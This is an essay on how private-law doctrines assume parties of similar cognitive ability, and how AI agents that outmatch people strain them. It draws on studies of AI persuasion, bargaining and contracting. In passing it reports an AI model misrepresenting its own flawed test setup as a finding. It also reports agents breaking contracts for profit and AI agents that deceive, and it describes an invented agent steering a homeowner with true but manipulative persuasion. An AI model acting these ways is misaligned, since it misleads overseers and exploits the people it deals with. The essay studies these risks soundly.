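# Legal rules that assume people of similar ability, and what happens when AI agents outmatch them

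## Bounded cognition and the legal rules built around it

Private law governs what people owe one another in matters such as sales, loans, leases, accidents, advice and medical treatment. Judges and legislators developed most of its rules for people who differ, sometimes greatly, in ability, but who all read at roughly the same speed, forget much of what they read and can weigh only a few considerations at once. Bounded cognition means these limits on what a person can read, remember, work out and attend to. Some rules are hard to defend unless both parties have these limits. For example, it seems fair to hold a buyer to terms she could have read when the seller also had to write them at human speed.

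An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on others, for example by negotiating or buying. By late 2026, such agents, alone or in teams, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, lists market research, product prototypes, household purchases and travel bookings among the tasks developers have built them for. The person or firm that puts an agent to work is its deployer, and the human the agent deals with is the counterparty. The capability gap is the difference in cognitive ability between the two sides. It varies with the task, so anyone who relies on it has to measure it for the task at hand.

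### Five legal terms

Common law is law that judges make by deciding cases, with later courts following earlier decisions. It began in England, and the United States, Australia and Singapore later adopted it. Legislatures can add to it or override it by statute. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. A tort is a wrong, other than breaking a contract, for which the victim can sue, such as careless driving or deceit. A defence is a reason a claim fails even though the claimant has proved everything the claim needs. For example, a man sued for the price of a horse has a defence if he shows that the seller threatened him into buying it.

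A remedy is what the court gives the winner, usually damages, meaning money. *Contracts between Legal Persons* (Kornhauser and MacLeod, 2010) opens with a remark by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes that the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not. Holmes was exaggerating, since courts sometimes cancel the contract or order a party to perform it, but he was right about the ordinary case.

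### The limits of calculation, and a contract rule that may reflect them

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, gave the standard account of why cognitive limits matter. Economists had modelled people as maximisers. The entry *Herbert Alexander Simon* in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics describes their typical person as a "lightning-quick calculator of costs and benefits". Simon objected that finding out about alternatives takes time and effort, and that nobody can know the consequences of many decisions. So people look only until they find something good enough. He called this satisficing, and the condition behind it bounded rationality. For example, someone hunting for a flat does not rank every flat in the city, but takes the first she sees that is dry and near her work.

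In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon was candid about what this costs the theorist. The older theory lets an economist predict behaviour from an armchair: describe the environment, assume perfect rationality, and the behaviour follows. A theory of bounded rationality makes far weaker assumptions about what people know and can compute, but somebody then has to go and watch how they decide. He also denied that market data favour the older theory. Demand curves slope downwards whether or not buyers maximise anything, because a price change alters what they can afford under almost any decision rule. (He took the point from Gary Becker, who was a friend of the older theory.)

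In the lecture, Simon wrote of "the limited computational powers of men and computers". Any decision-maker whose problem is too big for its means of calculation is boundedly rational, including an AI agent. But for many tasks the agent's limits are wider than a person's, and the gap between its limits and its counterparty's creates difficulty for private law.

Melvin Eisenberg, a contracts scholar at Berkeley, brought this psychology into contract law in a 1995 article, *The Limits of Cognition and the Limits of Contract*. He restated part of the argument in *The Emergence of Dynamic Contract Law* (2001), using the example of liquidated damages clauses, which fix in advance what a party will pay for breaking the contract. Courts generally enforce the terms people agree on without asking whether the price was fair. American courts, however, typically enforce a liquidated damages clause only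 if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss. Otherwise they reject it as a penalty.

Eisenberg's reason for singling out this clause is that parties mostly cannot weigh its gains against its costs. The judge Richard Posner thought competent parties would do so, and would include the clause only if the gains were greater. Parties can easily judge price, quantity and subject matter, but a contract can break down in more ways than they can imagine, let alone check the clause against. For most people, trying isn't worth the time either. Eisenberg supposes that parties perform at least 95 per cent of contracts. At that rate, an afternoon's thought that would save a party $1,000 if the deal collapsed is worth only $50 beforehand, too little to justify the afternoon.

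Other errors are less sensible. Eisenberg cites a study by Lynn Baker and Robert Emery of people about to marry, who correctly estimated that half of American couples would eventually divorce but put their own chance at zero. People also judge by whatever comes easily to mind and give too little weight to losses far in the future. Eisenberg concludes that the best reason for courts to scrutinize these clauses is that the clauses are systematically likely to contain such mistakes, even where neither side has exploited the other.

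Hillman (2000), in *The Limits of Behavioral Decision Theory in Legal Analysis*, disagreed, arguing that the same psychology can support the opposite rule. People dislike uncertainty, so they may value a fixed sum and bargain over it carefully. Hindsight also biases judges, who overestimate how well the parties could have forecast the loss. Parties are just as optimistic about other remote risks that their contracts allocate, yet courts enforce those terms. Hillman also thought that holding people to their terms might teach them to read their contracts. He would drop the special test for these clauses and rely on the general doctrines against oppression and unfair surprise.

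Hillman seriously weakens Eisenberg's explanation of one rule, but he does much less to weaken the broader claim that contract law already allows for the limits of cognition, which he largely accepts. His own example is the duty to read, which holds people to terms they could have read. Courts had relaxed it for consumers' standard forms because they recognised how little of a form a consumer can take in. Both men were writing about human parties. An AI agent that can work through thousands of ways for a deal to fail has little need of the protection Eisenberg describes, but its counterparty may need it more.

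Eisenberg's remark about children applies beyond damages clauses. Courts enforce bargains partly because people are normally good judges of their own interests. That reason does not extend to minors, so the rule needs an exception for them even though its wording covers them. On his view, nobody can apply a contract rule to a new kind of case by deduction alone, because they must also check whether the reasons for the rule still hold there.

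### Facts about people as reasons for rules

An older, philosophical version of this thought appears in chapter 9 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that law takes part of its content from plain facts about human beings. He listed five, which he called truisms: people are vulnerable to attack, they are approximately equal, their altruism is limited, their resources are limited, and their understanding and strength of will are limited. Given that most people want to go on living, each truism supplies a reason for having rules of a certain kind. For example, a society needs rules against violence because people are easily hurt, and some form of property because food takes work to grow.

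Hart distinguished these reasons from causes. Psychologists might discover, for example, that no legal system lasts unless parents feed young children in a certain way. Feeding them that way would then be one of the causes of law, but people wouldn't adopt a legal system for that reason.

Hart used "approximate equality" to mean that no individual is so much more powerful than the rest that he can dominate them for long without help. He thought people differ in strength and agility "and even more in intellectual capacity", but "even the strongest must sleep at times". Since nobody can count on winning, everybody has a reason to accept a system of mutual restraint. This rough equality also makes enforcement possible. If a few people were vastly more powerful than the others, the lawbreakers might be stronger than the law's supporters, and the weak would have to submit on whatever terms they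 could get. Hart saw something like this among states, whose great differences in strength had long kept international law from governing their vital interests.

In Hart's argument, limited understanding helps explain why law needs sanctions. He thought most people can see that rules about persons, property and promises benefit everyone, but they do not all understand their long-term interests equally well, and all of them are sometimes tempted by short-term gains. Sanctions are meant to keep those who follow the rules from losing out to those who break them.

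Hart said repeatedly that all of this is conditional. If human beings became nearly immune to attack by one another, as some animals with shells are, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. He also imagined people immensely stronger than others and "better able to dispense with rest", who would have much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. He wanted a separate category for statements that are true only while human beings and their world keep their main features. A legal rule that rests on such a statement loses that support when the facts change. It may still have other support, since most rules have more than one reason behind them, and courts keep applying a rule until someone changes it.

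Applying Hart's argument to private law stretches it somewhat. Hart was concerned with survival, and the equality he described is mainly equality of power. He did not discuss whether a consumer understands a loan agreement. But the form of his argument does not depend on survival. It combines a purpose with a fact about people to give a reason for a rule. Eisenberg's point about minors has the same form, with a more modest purpose.

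The abstract of the lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (University of Oxford, 2024) extends the argument from particular rules to governing by rules at all. It argues that people retain and process little information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. General rules help them work around these weaknesses. Agents without the weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law, and advanced AI systems might let people overcome them without general rules. The rule of law may therefore become less valuable.

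This argument is only a paragraph long and its conclusion is tentative, but it doesn't distinguish the limits of those who govern from the limits of those they govern. A very capable system might decide each case well without a general rule. The people subject to its decisions would still need to know beforehand what they may do, and their memory and time would be as limited as before. Kolt similarly argues that rules that AI agents adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power.

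### Agents in a legal system made for people

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI agents that generally outperform humans at cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. He expects these agents to have three roles. They will be subjects of law in practice, because their actions will either comply with it or break it. He describes a founder who uses one agent to scrape websites, another to search patent databases and a third to write forecasts for investors. The first may breach a site's terms of service, the second may infringe a patent, and the third may commit what would be fraud if a human did it. He also expects agents to be users, or "consumers", of law when they buy data under a contract or negotiate a licence. Finally, he expects them to make and enforce law. This has begun on a small scale. In 2023 a Brazilian city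 used AI to draft legislation on water meters.

The middle role probably matters most for private law, since the other party to the contract will often be a person. Kolt observes that much legal language describes human beings. Negligence law refers to a "reasonable person", and most crimes require a "guilty mind". Some scholars would adapt these ideas to machines. Others would leave them as they are and require agents to avoid any conduct that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. Kolt warns that agents that obey every existing rule could still do harm, because nobody wrote the rules for actors so fast and numerous.

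An AI agent is not a legal person, the term Kornhauser and MacLeod use for any human being, company or public body that the law allows to make binding agreements. A human being or a firm therefore has to make the contract and pay if something goes wrong. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand are also legal persons. He writes that most legal systems could extend the status to AI but none has to, and he argues that for now none should. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell the victim of a crash to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. Commerce does not need the change either, because American legislation on electronic transactions already validates deals that software makes for its users. The law treats the software as an extension of the user, so its errors bind the user just as a slip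 of the pen would.

Companies are also the best reason to doubt that any of this is new. Kolt himself raises the objection that corporations and governments have had superhuman capabilities for centuries and that private law has coped with them, though he calls its record "mixed". The comparison partly holds, since customers have long dealt with banks and insurers that knew far more than they did. But Chesterman points out that a corporation is a collection of human beings whose decisions can ultimately be traced to particular people, whereas an AI system may be opaque even to its makers. When a bank outwitted a borrower, it used to do so through employees who read and forgot at human speed, and a court could ask them what they had known. If an AI agent does the bargaining, there may be no such employee, and the court must then decide whose act and whose knowledge count.

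## How to test a legal rule for an assumption of similar minds

Few legal rules state the human limits they depend on, so people have to look for those limits deliberately. Privacy lawyers have done this for some time, because new technology has repeatedly removed obstacles that once kept people's affairs private.

### Privacy that depended on inconvenience

The legal scholar Harry Surden, in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), used the example of paper court records. Court files are open to the public and sometimes contain social security numbers and financial details. For a long time this did little harm, because anyone who wanted one person's details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search through thousands of pages. When courts put searchable records on public websites, people lost a privacy right in practice, even though no legislature had repealed one.

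Surden called the old obstacles "latent structural constraints". They exist only because of the state of technology, and they keep unwanted conduct rare although nobody designed them to. He distinguished them from explicit constraints, such as fences, which people build to keep others out. While a latent constraint lasts, it can work better than a law, which threatens a penalty only afterwards, because a search that takes too much money or effort doesn't happen. But the protection can vanish abruptly when technology makes the conduct easy, and legislators often notice only after it has gone. Surden also warned against reading much into the absence of a statute, since legislators may have decided to leave an interest unprotected or may never have needed to think about it.

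He reduced his method to three questions. Which cost does the new technology lower? What unwanted conduct did that cost hold back? What else could hold back that conduct while leaving the technology's other uses alone? The last question reflects a principle he called "least constraint". The old cost also held back harmless conduct, but its replacement should target only the harmful kind. For example, banning searchable court records would be a poor way to protect bank details, because the records are useful to historians.

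The U.S. Supreme Court used very similar reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had obtained Google's records of which phones were near a credit union when a man robbed it. The Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. It recalled from earlier cases that following a suspect for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and reasoned that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the vote was 6–3. The justices left open whether the warrant had made the search lawful.

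*Chatrie* limits the police and does not directly affect sellers. The Fourth Amendment test also depends on what privacy people reasonably expect, which gave the Court an obvious way to account for the lost obstacle. Many rules of private law give courts no such way. In Surden's examples, the obstacle took the place of a law that nobody had written, but private law usually has a rule already, and the obstacle helps make it fair. A test for private law therefore has to start with the rule.

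### An invented example: the solar lease

The facts of this example are invented. A homeowner signs a 20-year lease for solar panels after nine days of talk with a supplier's AI agent. Under the lease the supplier goes on owning the panels and she pays to use them. Every statement the agent made to her was true. It wrote the 41 pages of terms for her. The cash price of the panels is $24,000. The lease costs $210 a month, and the payment rises by 2.9 per cent a year. (What the payments add up to is a matter for the law of unfair bargains.)

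A human salesman could have told her only true things, talked to her for nine days, or had a lawyer draft terms just for her, but he probably would not have done all three to lease out one set of panels.

### Five questions to ask in order

1. Whose mind does the rule measure?
2. Is the rule an absolute threshold, a human-norm standard or a relative test?
3. Which human limit does it rely on?
4. What happens if that limit disappears on one side only?
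5. Did an older gap, such as the one between expert and layman, raise the same problem, and how did the law answer it?

A rule can depend on the mind of the counterparty, the deployer, both, or a hypothetical person. Rules about mental capacity depend only on the homeowner's mind. Fraud also depends on the supplier's, because the homeowner would have to prove scienter, meaning that whoever made a false statement knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. Under the objective theory of contract, a court asks what a hypothetical reasonable observer would take the parties' words and acts to mean. The distinction matters because a rule that depends only on the homeowner's mind gives the same result whether she dealt with a tired salesman or with a system that kept track of every word she wrote.

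The three types of test in the second question differ in what they compare. An absolute threshold is a fixed minimum that one person must reach, whoever the other side is. An adult who can understand a lease and weigh it up has the mental capacity to sign it, even if the supplier understands it far better. A human-norm standard compares conduct with that of an imagined ordinary person. Negligence law, for example, compares a driver's conduct with that of a reasonable driver. A relative test compares the two parties with each other. Undue influence, which lets a person undo a deal she made under the sway of someone she trusted or depended on, is mostly a relative test.

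The type of rule gives a first indication of where problems will arise. An absolute threshold stays the same however able the agent is, so people can predict the result, but the minimum may be too low to protect anyone. A human-norm standard stays the same only while courts imagine an unaided person, and it rises if they begin to imagine someone who has consulted an AI system. A relative test at least gives the judge a reason to consider the capability gap, but judges worked out how much inequality is too much by looking at gaps between people. If the gap between people and AI agents is larger than any of those, a relative test might catch nearly every dealing with an agent.

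### Finding the limit and taking it away

Surden's first question, about what a technology makes easier, is also a good way to find the limit that a rule relies on. For AI agents, five limits are worth checking: reading time, memory, speed, the effort of tailoring words to one person, and the difficulty of predicting what someone will do.

The solar lease involves all five. The agent can write 41 pages in minutes, but the homeowner has to read them at human speed. By the ninth day she has forgotten much of what it told her on the second, while it can reread every message. It can answer her at once at any hour and deal with thousands of other homeowners in the same week. A good salesman tries to predict which true remark will reassure a customer, and when, but he is often wrong. If the agent can predict this, it can steer the homeowner without lying.

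The cost of tailoring contracts is probably the easiest limit to overlook. Firms used to write one form for thousands of customers because individual drafting cost too much. The form was often harsh, but customers could compare notes about it, a journalist could expose it, and a court's ruling on one clause would in practice settle the matter for many others who had signed the same form. A contract written for one customer and seen by no one else gets much less of this scrutiny.

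Some rules depend on a human ability rather than a human limit. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, describes a strong legal presumption that people who deal face to face can tell whom they are dealing with. A robot that seems partly a machine and partly a companion weakens that presumption. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises a related argument about consumer law by the legal scholar Christoph Busch. Laws that require sellers to disclose facts assume that a person will evaluate those facts, an assumption that fails when the buyer leaves the purchase to an AI agent.

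To answer the fourth question, the tester imagines that the other side no longer has the limit, while the rule, its purpose and the human party stay the same, and considers whether the rule still serves its purpose. A nineteenth-century example shows why it matters that only one side changes. Some American states let a farmer claim for damage by stray cattle only if he had put up a proper fence. Fencing was expensive, so these statutes favoured cattle owners and kept the range open, as legislators intended. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, describes how barbed wire reversed the statutes' effect. Once farmers could fence large tracts cheaply, the same wording no longer kept the range open, although the cattle had not changed.

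The result may be quite different if both sides lose the limit. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that consumers' own AI agents could tailor legally relevant information to each user, where the law has so far relied on standard disclosures. If such an agent went through the 41 pages with the homeowner, reading time would matter much less. The agent would help less with the nine days of talk, unless it had been there for those too.

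### Four ways a rule can fail

When a rule no longer serves its purpose, the fault is usually one of four kinds:

- It protects too little: a ban on false statements does not stop an agent that misleads people with true ones.
- It voids too much: a rule that cancels every deal between very unequal minds would cancel a fair sale of a kettle by an AI agent.
- It demands the impossible: a duty to foresee whatever an AI system could foresee would make every human driver careless.
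- It loses the evidence it needs: a claim that depends on what the salesman knew gets nowhere if there was no salesman.

A rule can fail in two ways, and fixing one failure can cause the other. For example, if a legislature makes contracts easier to cancel because the old rule protected too little, the new rule may void too many.

Kolt gives examples close to the last two failures, though he is writing about law in general. He fears that AI systems that help make law may set standards of care that people cannot meet, because they would have to guard against an unfathomable number of risks. He also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines telling an AI to make the maximum profit legally. Schneier expects it to find some tricks that no human can comprehend, "which means we'll never realize they're happening". The problem would then go beyond a court lacking a witness, because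 nobody would know there was anything to sue about.

Bennett Moses calls the first two failures under-inclusiveness and over-inclusiveness, and treats them together as one of four kinds of legal problem that follow technological change. The others are a need for special laws, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, and obsolescence, where the premise behind a rule no longer holds. She points out that every rule fits its purpose imperfectly. Legislators usually accept the poor fit deliberately, perhaps to keep the rule clear or to reach a compromise, but nobody has made that choice when a new technology causes the poor fit. A judge who would normally respect it as the legislature's decision therefore has less reason to do so.

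But a rule can outlive its premise by decades. An 1872 California statute conclusively presumed that a husband was the father of his wife's child if the couple lived together and he was not impotent. This made sense when courts had few other ways to rule him out. Courts were hearing blood-test evidence by the 1930s, but California did not change the rule to admit it until 1980.

### Older gaps, and whether this one is different

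The fifth question helps lawyers avoid reinventing answers the law already has. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) likewise want lawyers to learn from earlier dilemmas about technology. One common answer is to put the duty on whichever side can now prevent the harm more easily. In 1842 a Massachusetts court refused to hold a railway liable for a worker's injury, partly because it thought workers were best placed to keep one another safe. According to Bennett Moses, power brakes and automatic couplers changed who could best prevent injuries, but companies had little incentive to fit them. Of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress made certain safety equipment compulsory, and an employer who went without it could no longer argue that the worker had accepted the risk.

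The law deals with gaps in knowledge in similar ways. Doctors must tell patients about the risks of an operation, and trustees must put their beneficiaries' interests first. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an earlier article by Kolt, treats the duty to act honestly as the common law's response to one side knowing more than the other, and finds it highly relevant to AI agents that can already deceive people.

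All this strengthens the objection that private law has long coped with companies far more capable than their customers, and so may need no special test for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that new technologies since the printing press have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that protected established firms and replaced old principles with brittle special rules. It concludes that the best tools are the general ones the common law already has. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, similarly finds existing contract doctrine flexible enough. The Regulatory Review reports that Maarten Herbosch, writing on tort law, rejects the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. He compares the difficulty of proving what caused an AI system's harm with problems courts already solve in medical malpractice cases.

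Zhai and Herbosch mostly address other problems. Zhai considers the legal status of autonomous systems, the validity of contracts they form and their unexpected outputs. Herbosch's proposals deal with matters such as flawed training data. In the solar lease, the supplier's agent worked as its deployer wanted, and it was much too capable for the homeowner to resist. The historical argument in *Law Proofing the Future* is harder to answer, because rules for unequal parties are old and many of them work.

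Whether an older answer will work again depends on what it relied on, so it helps to ask the third question again, this time about the answer. A patient who sues her surgeon can call another surgeon to explain what went wrong. That works because some human beings can follow what surgeons do. Kolt (2026), in the published version of his article, warns that the conventional ways of controlling someone who acts for others (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not be effective for AI agents, because their decisions may be uninterpretable and they work at unprecedented speed and scale.

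This suggests that the AI case would differ in kind if no human expert, even with plenty of time, could work out what an agent had done to its counterparty. It would also differ if an agent gave each person the close attention that a confidence trickster gives one victim, while dealing with as many people as a large company does. Older law could treat close attention and large scale as separate problems, because the trickster had limited time and the company had to use the same form for everybody. The number of abilities the gap covers also matters. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can often still tell that a doctor is rushing her or dodging a question. She may have no such check against an agent that is also better than she is at conversation. Human experts had limits of their own, a counterpart to Hart's truism that the strongest must sleep.

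In the solar lease, the objection is fairly strong for the written terms. An independent expert could read all 41 pages and say whether they were reasonable. The agent's messages may also survive in full, which would be better evidence than two people's memories of a doorstep conversation. The objection is weaker for the persuasion, because even a complete log of what the agent wrote may not show why it chose those words for her.

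### The doctrines sorted

Courts rarely say which limits they have in mind, so the last column of the table is an inference from each rule's purpose. Some of the labels are also simplifications. Unconscionability, for example, has a procedural side (how the parties made the contract) and a substantive side (what its terms are), and only the procedural side is clearly a relative test.

| Doctrine | Mind measured | Type of test | Human limit relied on |
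|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: whether the deployer knew a fact | The deployer's employees | Absolute threshold | Speed: people act slowly enough to know what they are doing |
| Assent under the objective theory | An imagined observer | Human-norm standard | Difficulty of predicting someone: neither side can tell what the other privately thinks |
| Duty to read | The person who signs, treated as an ordinary reader | Human-norm standard | Reading time, and the other side's cost of tailoring terms |
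| Fraud: scienter | The speaker | Absolute threshold | Memory and speed: a speaker makes few enough statements to know which are false |
| Fraud: justifiable reliance, meaning that the listener was entitled to believe the statement | The listener | Human-norm standard, adjusted for what she knew | Difficulty of predicting what she will fail to check |
| Unconscionability | Both parties | Relative test for how they made the contract, plus a review of its terms | Cost of tailoring: similar customers get similar terms, so a court can compare them |
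| Undue influence | Both parties | Relative test | Cost of tailoring: winning one person's trust takes time and attention |
| Mental capacity | The person making the decision | Absolute threshold | Difficulty of predicting someone: a person just above the minimum can usually cope with ordinary persuasion |
| Informed consent: materiality, meaning whether a fact would matter to the decision | An imagined reasonable patient, and in some places the actual one | Human-norm standard | Reading time and memory: the doctor has to select what to tell |
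| Negligence | An imagined ordinary person | Human-norm standard | Speed: nobody can watch for every danger at once |

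## Establishing how large the gap is

A judge who applies a relative test to the solar lease has to find out how much better the supplier's agent was than the homeowner at the tasks that decided the deal. Those were probably explaining the terms, answering her questions and persuading her to sign, which have little to do with skill at proving theorems.

### Why a general ranking is not enough

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that ranks AI models by overall ability and gives separate scores for some fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A lawyer who used the overall ranking to identify the better programmer would have picked the wrong model.

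A model can also do well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and still do a job badly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch's own staff do and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure, because somebody would still have to find and fix every mistake. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that need judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented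 this as a discovery about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index.

The solar supplier could rightly cite these results to show that even the best models fall short of competent people at some kinds of work. The homeowner could fairly reply that the agent's task was to talk to her, and models are much better at that than at planning research or designing charts.

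### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments (the plans were published before data collection) covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned an AI or a human partner and did not tell people which they had. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

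The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since all but the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, compared with the control group | The AI's lead over them |
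|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately as well as the averages, and even the most persuasive human's estimate was no higher than the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

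The debaters were not significantly more persuasive after coaching, although they made more factual claims. The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters instead of beating them. Without those limits, the AI had written 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written about 54 words in 95 seconds. The limited AI also made far fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

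So a large part of this gap comes from speed and how much text the other person has to take in, two of the five limits worth checking in any rule. But even the slowed AI matched coached champions, who moved opinion about twice as far as ordinary members of the public did.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

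These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. This fading may limit the harm in politics, where people can change their minds before the next vote. It helps a homeowner who signs on the ninth day less, because her 20-year lease still binds her after the persuasion has worn off.

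A court should be careful about applying these numbers to a sale. A £1 gift is a much smaller matter than a lease, and the people in the study were online volunteers talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the experts they tested. A court would want to compare the agent with those people. The experiments also compare an AI persuader with a human persuader, whereas the capability gap is between the agent and the person it deals with. The comparison is still useful because courts have long experience of skilled human persuaders. If an agent is clearly more persuasive than those humans, the court has some reason to think the gap is wider than in the older cases.

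Some people may notice that an agent is unreliable and start to resist it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Their partners, either paid humans or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers knew the advice might not help them.

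Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people followed Claude 46 per cent of the time and humans 35 per cent. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of answers right. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent when a human misled them and to 55 per cent when Claude did. It rose to 82 per cent with honest advice from Claude and to 78 per cent with honest advice from a human.

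But Claude's lead over the humans shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave it at about four points by the end. The decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people confidently rejected one of its bad arguments, they trusted it less on later questions. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3's early lead also shrank. Over the whole quiz, DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

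This suggests that long contact can protect people against an agent that keeps saying false things. It may do little for the homeowner, because everything the supplier's agent told her was true, and Liu and colleagues found no significant decline when the models argued for correct answers. Nine days of accurate messages might have made her more trusting.

### Bargaining and drafting

The evidence on bargaining is more mixed, and most of it does not come from AIs bargaining with people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods among 69 of the company's San Francisco employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents then bargained for them without human involvement.

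Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People handed over the goods for only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Because many items sold in more than one run, the company could compare prices for the same item. A seller with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the advantage was about a fifth of the median price, or about an eighth of the mean. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. By contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether it sold things or on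 the prices it got.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

Project Deal measures a gap between two AI models, using volunteers who all worked for the company that made the models. It does not show how a person would have done against either model. Its fairness finding is probably the most useful to a court, because if people on the losing side of a small gap cannot tell they are at a disadvantage, a customer's satisfaction is poor evidence that there was no gap.

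*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared humans with AI models in a trading game. Groups of three traded coloured chips, and each player had private values for most of the colours. First, 216 people played for money, and then AI players played from the same starting positions. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62 per cent of the greatest possible gain and groups of humans captured 59 per cent, nearly a tie. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than either. Both models date from 2024.

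The best bargainer was a statistical program that was written for this one game and could do nothing else. It captured 74 to 80 per cent across the different versions. A capability gap in bargaining therefore does not require general intelligence, and the strongest player would not have stood out in a general ranking.

The tie between humans and GPT-4o is weaker evidence of equal skill than it looks, because people played only people and models played only models. GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o accepted. That habit could leave it worse off against a tougher opponent. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who recognise such an agent may bargain harder against it. In that case, the human would be the stronger party.

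AI agents also have trouble negotiating contracts that hold up when unexpected things happen. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulation in which two agents negotiate a catering supply contract and then carry it out while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. When little could go wrong, the agents agreed on good contracts. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models produced a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The agents seldom added clauses for things that might go wrong unless prompted to.

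Eisenberg thought human parties were bad at foreseeing how a contract might break down. An agent could do much better, but these agents had a similar weakness. A court therefore shouldn't assume that an agent foresaw a problem just because a very capable one could have. The agents also broke their contracts in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, often for extra profit, which is a good reason to be wary of dealing with them but not evidence that they are cleverer than the people they deal with.

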